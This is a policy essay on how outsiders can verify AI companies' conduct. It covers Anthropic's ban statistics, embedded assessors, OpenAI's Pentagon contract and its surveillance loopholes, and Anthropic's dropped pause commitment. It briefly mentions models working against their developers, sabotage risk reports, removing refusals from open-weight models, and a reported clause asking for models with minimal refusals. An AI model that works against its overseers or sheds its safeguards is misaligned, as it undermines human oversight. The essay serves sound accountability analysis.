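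Anthropic's published ban totals don't show how many of the bans were for breaking its usage policy. The company tells users that it may ban an account for repeated violations of that policy, for breaching its terms of service, or for signing up from an unsupported country, but it gives one total for all bans. Its description of that total has also changed. In August 2025, Anthropic described taking action against users who violated its usage policy. By January 2026, the description also covered its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. The company may have started counting more kinds of ban, or may only have described the same count more accurately.

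Child abuse is the only subject with a breakdown. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 involved a file that matched a known image or video, 2,018 came from software that looks for new material, and 193 concerned conduct such as grooming. The remaining 254 reports have no category.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often Anthropic bans people by mistake. In the first half of 2026, it reversed 42,000 bans, about 10.6% of those appealed, up from 3.3% in the previous six months. If every wrongly banned user appealed and Anthropic judged each appeal correctly, those 42,000 were the only mistakes, or 0.4% of all bans. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million mistakes. The true number is probably somewhere in this wide range, because innocent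 users have more reason to appeal.

| What an outsider might ask | What Anthropic publishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| How common is rule-breaking? | Accounts banned | Total number of accounts, and how many it checked |
| Which rules do people break? | Reports of child abuse material | Bans and warnings for each rule |
| How many offenders escape? | Nothing | An estimate of violations that its systems missed |
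| How often is a ban a mistake? | Appeals and reversals | An independent review of a random sample of bans |
| Do large customers get the same treatment? | Nothing | Separate figures for consumers and businesses |

The number of users who break the policy without being caught matters most and is the hardest to find out. As with corporate fraud, it can't be inferred from the known cases, and a company that looked harder for violations would seem to have more of them.

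European law gives outsiders a little more information. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers how the company moderates content and handles complaints, but only for certain features of its Claude chatbot, such as web search.

Anthropic also publishes threat intelligence reports that describe malicious users and their methods, and OpenAI and Google have published similar ones. These reports show that the companies catch some serious offenders, but each company chooses which cases to describe and has little reason to include a customer it noticed too late.

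### Uses that outsiders can't test

All the methods described so far apply to the standard product. A company can also supply a model under a private contract, as OpenAI has done with the Pentagon, and the model may then run on a network that outsiders can't reach. Testing the public version wouldn't show whether the government's version refuses the same requests.

Other customers can negotiate exceptions too. Klyman points out that a weapons manufacturer would break a policy that bans weapons development unless it had a custom contract with the developer. If it had such a contract, the public might believe that a use was banned when the developer had already allowed it. Conversely, some developers release a model under a licence with no restrictions for non-commercial users, but impose restrictions on business customers in contracts that nobody else sees.

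Many customers get their models from a cloud provider instead of the developer. In 2024, Amazon Web Services offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic's usage policy differed considerably from each of the others. Amazon would have needed a separate system of checks to enforce each developer's policy, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud providers had built such systems. If a customer misuses a model through one of these services, an outsider can't tell whether the developer, the provider or neither was monitoring its use.

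Usage policies are hardest to enforce on open-weight models, even though these models are the easiest to test. Anyone can download a copy and see what it refuses, but they can also remove the refusals and run the model on a private computer, where the developer can't see how it is used. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released their main model with open weights. They could still threaten to sue, but their licences rest on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Cautious companies will probably obey the licence anyway, but developers have little power to make anyone else comply.

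### What the embedded assessors will look at

People working inside a company could see much of what outsiders can't. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would admit embedded assessors, independent researchers who work on a company's premises with access to internal information.

Anthropic (2026) says in *An update on independent evaluators* that it gave a team from METR "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their published conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms are better than the earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings"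 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked their review altogether, though it redacted nothing.

The right to redact has already limited what readers can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe in general terms what was missing, so readers know how far they have to take METR's word.

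OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable. Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI turned down, and it will give the unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

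According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Critics told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

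None of OpenAI's four assessments covers enforcement of its usage policies. The company describes their focus as "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use", which leaves out what customers do. METR, for example, will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo will look for signs that models are working against their developers. An assessor could do this work well without learning whether OpenAI had ever closed a customer's account for using its models for surveillance.

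Anthropic's arrangements leave more room for outsiders to check enforcement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the work includes testing the safeguards on its models, and that embedded evaluators can verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". That verification could extend to the usage policy, but the announcement doesn't mention checking account bans or customers' exemptions. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

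## What did public scrutiny of OpenAI's Pentagon contract achieve?

Customer contracts usually stay private, but on February 28, 2026, OpenAI published two paragraphs of its agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. That weekend, lawyers, former officials, employees and anonymous readers found gaps in the wording, and by Monday night the company had announced new terms.

### How OpenAI got the contract

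The dispute began with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a contract in July 2025 to build AI prototypes for the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million apiece, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) traces the conflict to this order. Usage policies often forbid things that the law allows, and Hegseth wanted models without such limits on military work.

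Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on February 26 that it could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's demands, and the company said the latest wording "made virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026). The next day Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would force military suppliers to stop using its products in their Pentagon work. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

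Hours after Hegseth's announcement, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had reached its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, listed three "red lines". The Pentagon would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed that the agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

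This was puzzling, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on two of the same limits. Tillipman attributes the difference to the kind of limit each company had asked for. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's contract defined its limits by existing laws and Pentagon policies, which left the government to interpret them. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, wrote that the contract simply permitted "all lawful use", according to The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026).

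### Could the Pentagon analyse data it had bought?

The published excerpt began by letting the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then listed laws that intelligence work had to follow and barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities".

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that US law lets the government buy Americans' web-browsing records from data brokers and does not stop it from using AI to analyse them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*). On that reading, the Pentagon could buy millions of people's records and ask a model to list everyone who seems to oppose a war. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, reached much the same conclusion about the law. It noted one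 main exception, for certain phone location data, which comes from a 2018 Supreme Court ruling.

The ban on monitoring might not have covered this search either. The Pentagon could argue that records on sale to any buyer are not "private information", or that a search with a stated purpose and written procedures is not "unconstrained". In the past, the work of reading so much material protected people more than the law did. The anonymous readers argued that AI removes this protection, because a model could read every message in a database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

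Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied to one critic that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. Her claim is inconsistent with the government's own records. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cited a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes purchases of such data, including by the Department of Defense. In 2021, the Pentagon also told Senator Ron Wyden that lawyers at one of its intelligence agencies had approved the use of purchased location data.

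OpenAI's better reply was that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But this depends on what the Pentagon counts as surveillance, so the critics had the stronger argument about the published wording. Another part of the contract could have closed the gap, but OpenAI negotiated a new clause in response instead of pointing to an existing one.

### Would a dated directive freeze the rules?

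The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies, though not the law. OpenAI said that such changes would not loosen the contract, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Policy changes matter most for autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon governs mainly through its own Directive 3000.09.

The excerpt cites that directive with its date, January 25, 2023. When a critic asked what froze the rules, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, pointed to such "date stamps". The anonymous readers noticed that nothing else in the excerpt had one. The National Security Act of 1947, for example, has a year only as part of its name.

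In addition, the date appears in a sentence about testing weapons systems before deployment, while the sentence that limits autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" has no date. So even if the date freezes the testing rules, the Pentagon could arguably relax the limit on autonomous weapons by changing its policy on human control.

The readers first argued that the clauses on specific laws did not automatically override the opening permission for "all lawful purposes". On March 2 they added, in OpenAI's favor, that the permission did not automatically override those clauses either, and that specific wording tends to take priority over general wording. But a contract that names a policy may mean whatever version is in force at the time. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, was confident that this one did unless it explicitly stated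 otherwise, and a national security law expert the readers consulted agreed. The readers also stressed that they had not seen most of the contract, so a definition elsewhere in it could prove OpenAI right.

Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, so he is not a neutral expert. The Intercept added this connection to its article about a week after quoting him.

Freezing the directive might not achieve much. The directive sets out how the Pentagon can develop and deploy autonomous weapons, and it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining "appropriate".

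OpenAI also argued, on technical rather than legal grounds, that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons, because they would run only in the cloud and such weapons need a model on the device. The anonymous readers replied that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot can. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thought this unrealistic. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (Windows on Theory, 2026), he argued that the main attraction of autonomous drones is that they keep working when an enemy jams their signals. That makes a cloud-controlled drone a poor weapon, though the contract could still permit one. Barak accepted that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets.

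### What the amendment changed

On March 2 Altman posted a memo to employees admitting that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". He had asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to rework the deal, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*. The two sides had agreed on new wording but not yet signed it.

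| Subject | Published on February 28 | Added on March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned conduct | "unconstrained monitoring" | "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Data covered | "private information" | Includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies | No exclusion | Excluded unless they sign a new agreement, according to OpenAI |
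| Autonomous weapons | Limits tied to law and Pentagon policy | No change |

The wording on bought data changed substantially. Under the old wording, the Pentagon could have defended the web-browsing search by arguing that the records were not private. Under the new wording, it would have to make the much harder argument that a search for American dissenters was not deliberate monitoring. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the new wording "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted that it did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Legal experts who spoke to The Atlantic thought the new wording at least implied limits beyond existing law.

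### Why OpenAI reopened the deal

Criticism of the contract's wording best explains what the amendment contained. OpenAI filled the gap critics had described on purchased data and did not change the weapons clause. But Anthropic had reportedly sought a similar guarantee in its own talks, so OpenAI may have known about the problem before outsiders read the excerpt.

Employees probably did more to make the company act quickly. Hundreds of staff at OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and one OpenAI researcher wrote publicly that the deal was not "worth it". The Information reported that Altman, Mulligan and Barak tried to calm their colleagues by explaining the contract in more detail. Altman also announced the amendment in a memo to staff before sharing it publicly.

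US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app also rose on February 28, to almost four times the previous day's number (a 295% increase), according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis by the data company Sensor Tower. The percentage doesn't show how many users OpenAI lost. OpenAI published the excerpt that day, so many of the people who uninstalled the app were probably reacting to news of the deal rather than its clauses.

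The rivalry with Anthropic strengthened this pressure. Critics could compare OpenAI's conduct with Anthropic's refusal, and unhappy customers had an alternative in Anthropic's Claude app, which reached the top of Apple's App Store chart that weekend. Barak observed that Anthropic's earlier defence contract had attracted relatively little attention, which suggests that people read OpenAI's clauses so closely because of the quarrel.

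The Pentagon had its own reason to compromise, because a quick agreement with OpenAI made Anthropic look unreasonable. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department was always willing to negotiate, as it had with OpenAI, but that Anthropic had "personal vendettas".

All these pressures arrived within about three days, so their effects are hard to separate. Most plausibly, staff and customers made OpenAI want a better deal, and OpenAI learned from the close readings which clause to fix. Tillipman likewise attributes the amendment to public backlash, not formal legal review. The amendment did not satisfy everyone, and five days later an OpenAI robotics manager announced her resignation over the contract, according to AFP's report in Space War (2026).

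### What "intentionally" still leaves open

The new clause bans using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. US agencies have long distinguished intentional surveillance of Americans from "incidental" collection, in which they gather Americans' data while looking for something else. An agency may know in advance that incidental collection will happen.

In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) describes how a US military command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the military would have obtained location data on about 980,000 Americans and could still argue that it had not deliberately tracked any of them.

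The government has also long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. The new clause addresses this gap by covering the "use" of bought data, but only when that use amounts to tracking, surveillance or monitoring, and the published text defines none of these words. Building a file on one named American would probably count as tracking. It is less clear whether scoring everyone in a bought database for links to a foreign group would count if Americans happened to be among them.

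The words "personal or identifiable" raise a similar problem. A broker may sell records without names, and Barak cites research showing that language models can identify people on a large scale in supposedly anonymous data. The clause leaves unclear whether such records count as identifiable before a model has linked them to people. The Atlantic asked OpenAI for definitions, but OpenAI gave none.

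The ban opens with the phrase "consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman points out that this phrase could reinforce the ban or limit it to what is already illegal. EFF, a digital rights group, objects that the government has often interpreted those laws loosely enough to permit mass surveillance.

None of this means the Pentagon plans to exploit the wording. Lewin said the government intended to honour the contract and had never sought to use AI for mass domestic surveillance. But the ban would be much easier to enforce if it also covered incidental results the Pentagon could foresee, as Tillipman suggests.

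### The parts nobody outside can read

Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the contract's terms. On March 3 she told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." As a compromise, some analysts and OpenAI employees proposed that independent lawyers read the whole contract and advise concerned staff.

The exclusion of intelligence agencies shows why the missing text matters. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon had "affirmed" this exclusion, but published no clause containing it, and Carson doubted that one existed. Barak wrote that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any future work with these agencies. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise, but they would probably need a leak to learn that OpenAI had quietly broken it.

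OpenAI puts much of its trust in technical safeguards. It says that it controls the software that checks how the Pentagon uses its models, and that engineers with security clearances will help to oversee the system. Barak thought that critics had focused too much on "legalese". Mass surveillance takes many requests, he argued, so even an imperfect safeguard could prevent it. If a filter has a chance $p$ of catching each request, and catches or misses each one independently, its chance of catching at least one of $n$ requests is

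$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If misses were independent, a filter that catches only 1% of forbidden requests would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one of 500. But they probably aren't independent. A filter that can't detect one kind of request may miss it all 500 times, and a single request might cover an entire database.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a lawful request that it dislikes. Tillipman asks whether OpenAI's control of its safeguards or the Pentagon's right to any lawful use would prevail. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and said he hoped the government would tolerate the safeguards because OpenAI's models were so good.

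OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Tillipman warns that termination would come too late to prevent the misuse, and that OpenAI's other remedies depend on the type of contract, which the company did not disclose.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Some of the missing text emerged in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents after suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents showed that the February 27 deal amended OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, and that OpenAI engineers could work in military commands. The amendment also had a section called "System Oversight", which might have answered some of the critics' questions, but the government had redacted all of it.

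The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a contract document labelled "P00003" required OpenAI to test and refine national security "Mission Models" that would "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version of P00003.

That clause, if OpenAI accepted it, would be hard to reconcile with the company's later assurance that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought the clause probably meant few safeguards or none. It could also mean fewer mistaken refusals, such as a model declining to discuss weapons with soldiers who have a legitimate reason to ask. The document didn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

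OpenAI and the Pentagon say that the clause appeared only in a draft. The government's account changed several times:

1. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.
2. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version.
3. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that confirmation.
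4. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the Pentagon would share the correct one, but gave no definite date.

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had "never agreed" to such language and had rejected it when the Pentagon proposed it. The Pentagon's denial was narrower. It said only that the phrase was not in any "active" contract, which would be true even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained it.

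The draft explanation is plausible. Two versions could have had the same label, as happened with Meta's safety framework, and OpenAI may have signed the one without the clause. A government lawyer also has good reason to correct a mistake made during a lawsuit. But the government redacted the text of a section in the February 27 amendment that has the same heading as the section that contained the clause. No corrected document appears to have become public by early December 2026, so outsiders can't check who is right.

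### Where scrutiny worked and where it stopped

Public scrutiny of the published clauses succeeded at all six steps in about three days. OpenAI published the wording, and the quarrel with Anthropic ensured people noticed it. Understanding it was harder, because words such as "surveillance" have narrower meanings in national security law than in ordinary English, but several experts were willing to help. Critics could then compare the clauses with OpenAI's red lines and publicise the gaps. The last step, a response from someone with power, was unusually easy because Altman could ask the Pentagon directly for new terms.

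Scrutiny of the rest of the contract depended on a lawsuit and was only partly successful. The Intercept noticed the clause on refusals and understood why it mattered, but could not compare it with the final text. Publicity led both parties to issue denials but did not produce the document that would have settled the matter.

Whether the Pentagon keeps to the contract is even harder to check, because its requests to the models run on classified networks, where the public can't see what it asks for or what OpenAI's safeguards block. In other cases an insider could reveal this, but here the insiders are soldiers, officials and engineers with security clearances, who could be prosecuted for revealing classified information. Barak made a similar point about the National Security Agency, whose overreach the public might never have heard of without Edward Snowden.

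## Does being watched make companies promise less?

One objection to public scrutiny is that it gives companies a reason to be vague, because outsiders can catch a company breaking a precise promise but rarely a vague one. The better outsiders get at checking, the stronger that reason becomes. OpenAI, for example, published two paragraphs of its Pentagon contract and spent the weekend defending them. If it had published only a sentence about responsible use, critics would have had far less to criticize.

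### A company choosing what to promise

Suppose a company is deciding what to say about safety testing. A precise promise, such as "outside experts will test every major model for four weeks before release", earns it goodwill worth 10 points. A vague one, such as "we test our models rigorously", earns 6, and silence earns nothing. There is a 30% chance that keeping the precise promise will become painful, perhaps because a rival is about to release first. Keeping it would then cost 20 points. Breaking it would cost 40, but only if outsiders notice, which happens with probability $q$. The company will choose whichever is cheaper, so the precise promise is worth

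$$10 - 0.3 \times \min(20,\ 40q).$$

If outsiders are a tenth as likely to catch a breach of the vague promise, that promise is worth $6 - 0.3 \times 4q$.

| Promise | Value when $q$ is 20% | Value when $q$ is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 7.6 | 4.0 |
| Vague | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Under weak scrutiny, the company makes the precise promise and breaks it when keeping it becomes painful, because the expected penalty is only 8 points. Under strong scrutiny, the expected penalty is 24 points, so a company that has already made the precise promise keeps it, but a company that is still choosing prefers a vague one.

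The result depends heavily on how much credit people give vague promises. If the vague promise earned 4 points of goodwill instead of 6, it would be worth about 3.3 under strong scrutiny, and the company would choose the precise one.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic's first safety framework implied that the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of the framework, in February 2026.

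Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the old policy demanded for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

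None of these reasons concerns scrutiny. Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of defining the future safeguards so that compliance would be easy. That would have been the quiet shift to vaguer promises that the objection predicts. Instead, Anthropic gave up the main commitment openly, although it made many smaller changes without announcing them.

The remaining pause commitment is hard to check. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all such competitors have contained the risk. Both conditions depend on what Anthropic believes about its rivals' unreleased models, and it admits that it will often lack the information to judge. However, it now also promises regular risk reports and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, so outsiders can check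 what it publishes more easily than before.

### Pressure to find nothing dangerous

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky, provides better evidence for the objection. Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite of Anthropic's. Under the old version, declaring that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have greatly harmed it. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

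Anthropic faced such a decision two weeks before version 3.0. In its version log, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the company's incentives had influenced such a close judgement.

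This pressure came mainly from the downsides of pausing, but another of Karnofsky's remarks bears more directly on scrutiny. He was frustrated that many people saw any loosening of the policy as dishonourable, and writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had seen changes that way. This is unusually direct testimony that public reactions can discourage ambitious promises, but it is one employee's guess about what he would have done, written in defence of a change he had led.

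Critics had good reason to treat the policy as firm. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. The company had also gained goodwill from making a firm promise, so it could hardly expect people to treat the policy as a draft.

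Karnofsky also says scrutiny improved Anthropic's conduct. He credits the old policy with making the company's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required many busy teams to cooperate. After Anthropic published a report on these safeguards, employees considering a change often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This discouraged them from weakening the safeguards, though it didn't forbid any particular change.

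An earlier revision also seems to fit the objection. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months and listed a need for "more flexibility" among its lessons. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post from the time, objected that the company now promised only to check "routinely" whether an evaluation was due. But Anthropic disclosed the delay itself, and its explanation that the short interval led to rushed tests is plausible.

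### A second document for California

When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025, it cited its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of what the law would require. But it kept that policy voluntary and used a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with the law.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, criticises the compliance framework for defining tiers of risk without setting binding safeguards for them. As a result, the framework was legally binding but vague, and Anthropic's more detailed policy had no legal force. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find the company in compliance, because it designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

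Anthropic does not appear to have answered this criticism directly. In December 2025, before Gallagher made the criticism, Anthropic explained that the voluntary policy would describe what it thought best practice should be, even where that went beyond the law. This defence is reasonable, because a company that can be fined for falling short of its most ambitious document will probably write a less ambitious one, and having two documents avoids that. The defence weakened two months later, when Anthropic loosened the voluntary policy as well.

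### Military rules that keep options open

Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's Geopolitics Team for about three years and often gave feedback on the company's military usage policies before leaving in June 2025. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she writes that such policies across the industry are vague and change often, which lets company leaders preserve "optionality".

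Shoker found few specifics in the wording that replaced OpenAI's military ban in 2024. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Pentagon trial of drone swarms was using the company's open models. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that any such use had to comply with the company's usage policy. Shoker points out that people could read the policy in more than one way. Whether the trial complied depended partly on whether turning spoken orders into digital commands for a weapon counts as helping to build one. The public could therefore learn very little from OpenAI's assurance.

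Shoker has inside knowledge of the subject but relied only on public reporting for the essay, so it is an informed interpretation. Wanting to keep options open is also a different motive from fearing exposure. A company that hopes to win military customers might prefer vague rules even if nobody outside read them. Shoker tells readers that they are one of the "invisible pressures" on these policies, but doesn't say whether their pressure makes the wording more or less precise.

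### Competition, the law or the audience?

Competition alone, without public scrutiny, may explain Anthropic's retreat. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for training runs would not tolerate the cost.

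The law better explains the compliance framework. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for SB 53, as one would expect if companies were trying to limit what a court could hold them to. SB 53's fines are trivial for either company, but a state lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

If scrutiny were the main cause of vagueness, the most closely watched companies would make the weakest promises. But when Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks in 2025, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, which gets much less press attention, scored lowest, at 8%. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because a company that cares more about safety may both promise more and attract more attention.

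These cases can't isolate the effect of scrutiny. Competition, legislation and public attention all increased over the same period, and companies rarely explain why they chose their wording. A better test would compare similar companies before and after a watchdog began tracking only some of them.

A company that promises less may still behave well. On November 30, 2026, nine months after it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people had protested outside the company's headquarters that month, but that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive. Critics may have influenced the delay, but without a published condition for pausing, they can't tell whether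 Anthropic paused as early or for as long as it should have.

Attention can also reward companies for good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes this idea but worries that candidates may exaggerate how much they care about a practice in order to fit in.

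### What surgeons' report cards did

Medicine offers clearer evidence that people avoid hard cases when they are measured. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on death rates from heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and three co-authors, compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. After the report cards appeared, surgeons operated on healthier patients. The report cards also improved how patients were matched to hospitals, but overall costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for the sickest patients.

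The published rates were adjusted for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon can notice frailty that the formula doesn't measure, so turning away a frail patient could still improve the surgeon's score. An AI company has even more control over its record, because it writes the promises itself. If a watchdog counts only broken promises, a company can get a perfect score by promising nothing difficult.

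Disclosure worked better in American mines. A 2010 law required mine owners registered with the US financial regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so the law mainly made them more visible. Hans Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that, compared with other mines, these owners' mines had a fall in safety citations and injuries. Labour productivity fell too, which suggests that the owners made real and costly changes.

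The mine owners had less opportunity for gaming, because the law specified what they had to report and federal inspectors wrote the citations. This may explain the different results, although surgery and mining differ in many other ways.

### Making vagueness less attractive

One remedy is to score both what a company promises and whether it keeps those promises. Stelling and colleagues found that a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That makes it harder for companies to argue that stronger promises are impractical. But the study checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a company could raise its score with promises it never carries out. A watchdog would need to publish both scores, and could rank a company that keeps nine of ten firm promises above one that makes none.

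Critics could also treat an explained change less harshly than an unexplained one. Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits. If critics punish every revision equally, a company gains nothing by explaining itself, but a promise is worth little if any explanation excuses changing it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders already see AI companies' safety commitments as worthless. Critics might fairly give credit only when a company announces the change and its reasons before the old promise would have constrained it.

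A promise can also be precise without being firm. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists a nonbinding goal to build a system that finds ways around its weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The company set a deadline of January 1, 2027, rated its confidence as moderate, and recorded the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. Readers can see what the goal was, but they have to trust the company's assessment that it succeeded.

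Lawmakers could go further and require every framework to contain certain commitments. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer and former White House adviser, has argued against prescriptive standards. According to Gallagher, Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. Karnofsky's experience gives this some support. He worries that Anthropic's focus on stopping the theft of model weights led it to neglect more ordinary security. If a legislature had required that focus, it might have taken years to correct the mistake.

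Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't want companies to write their own either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop ways to achieve them.

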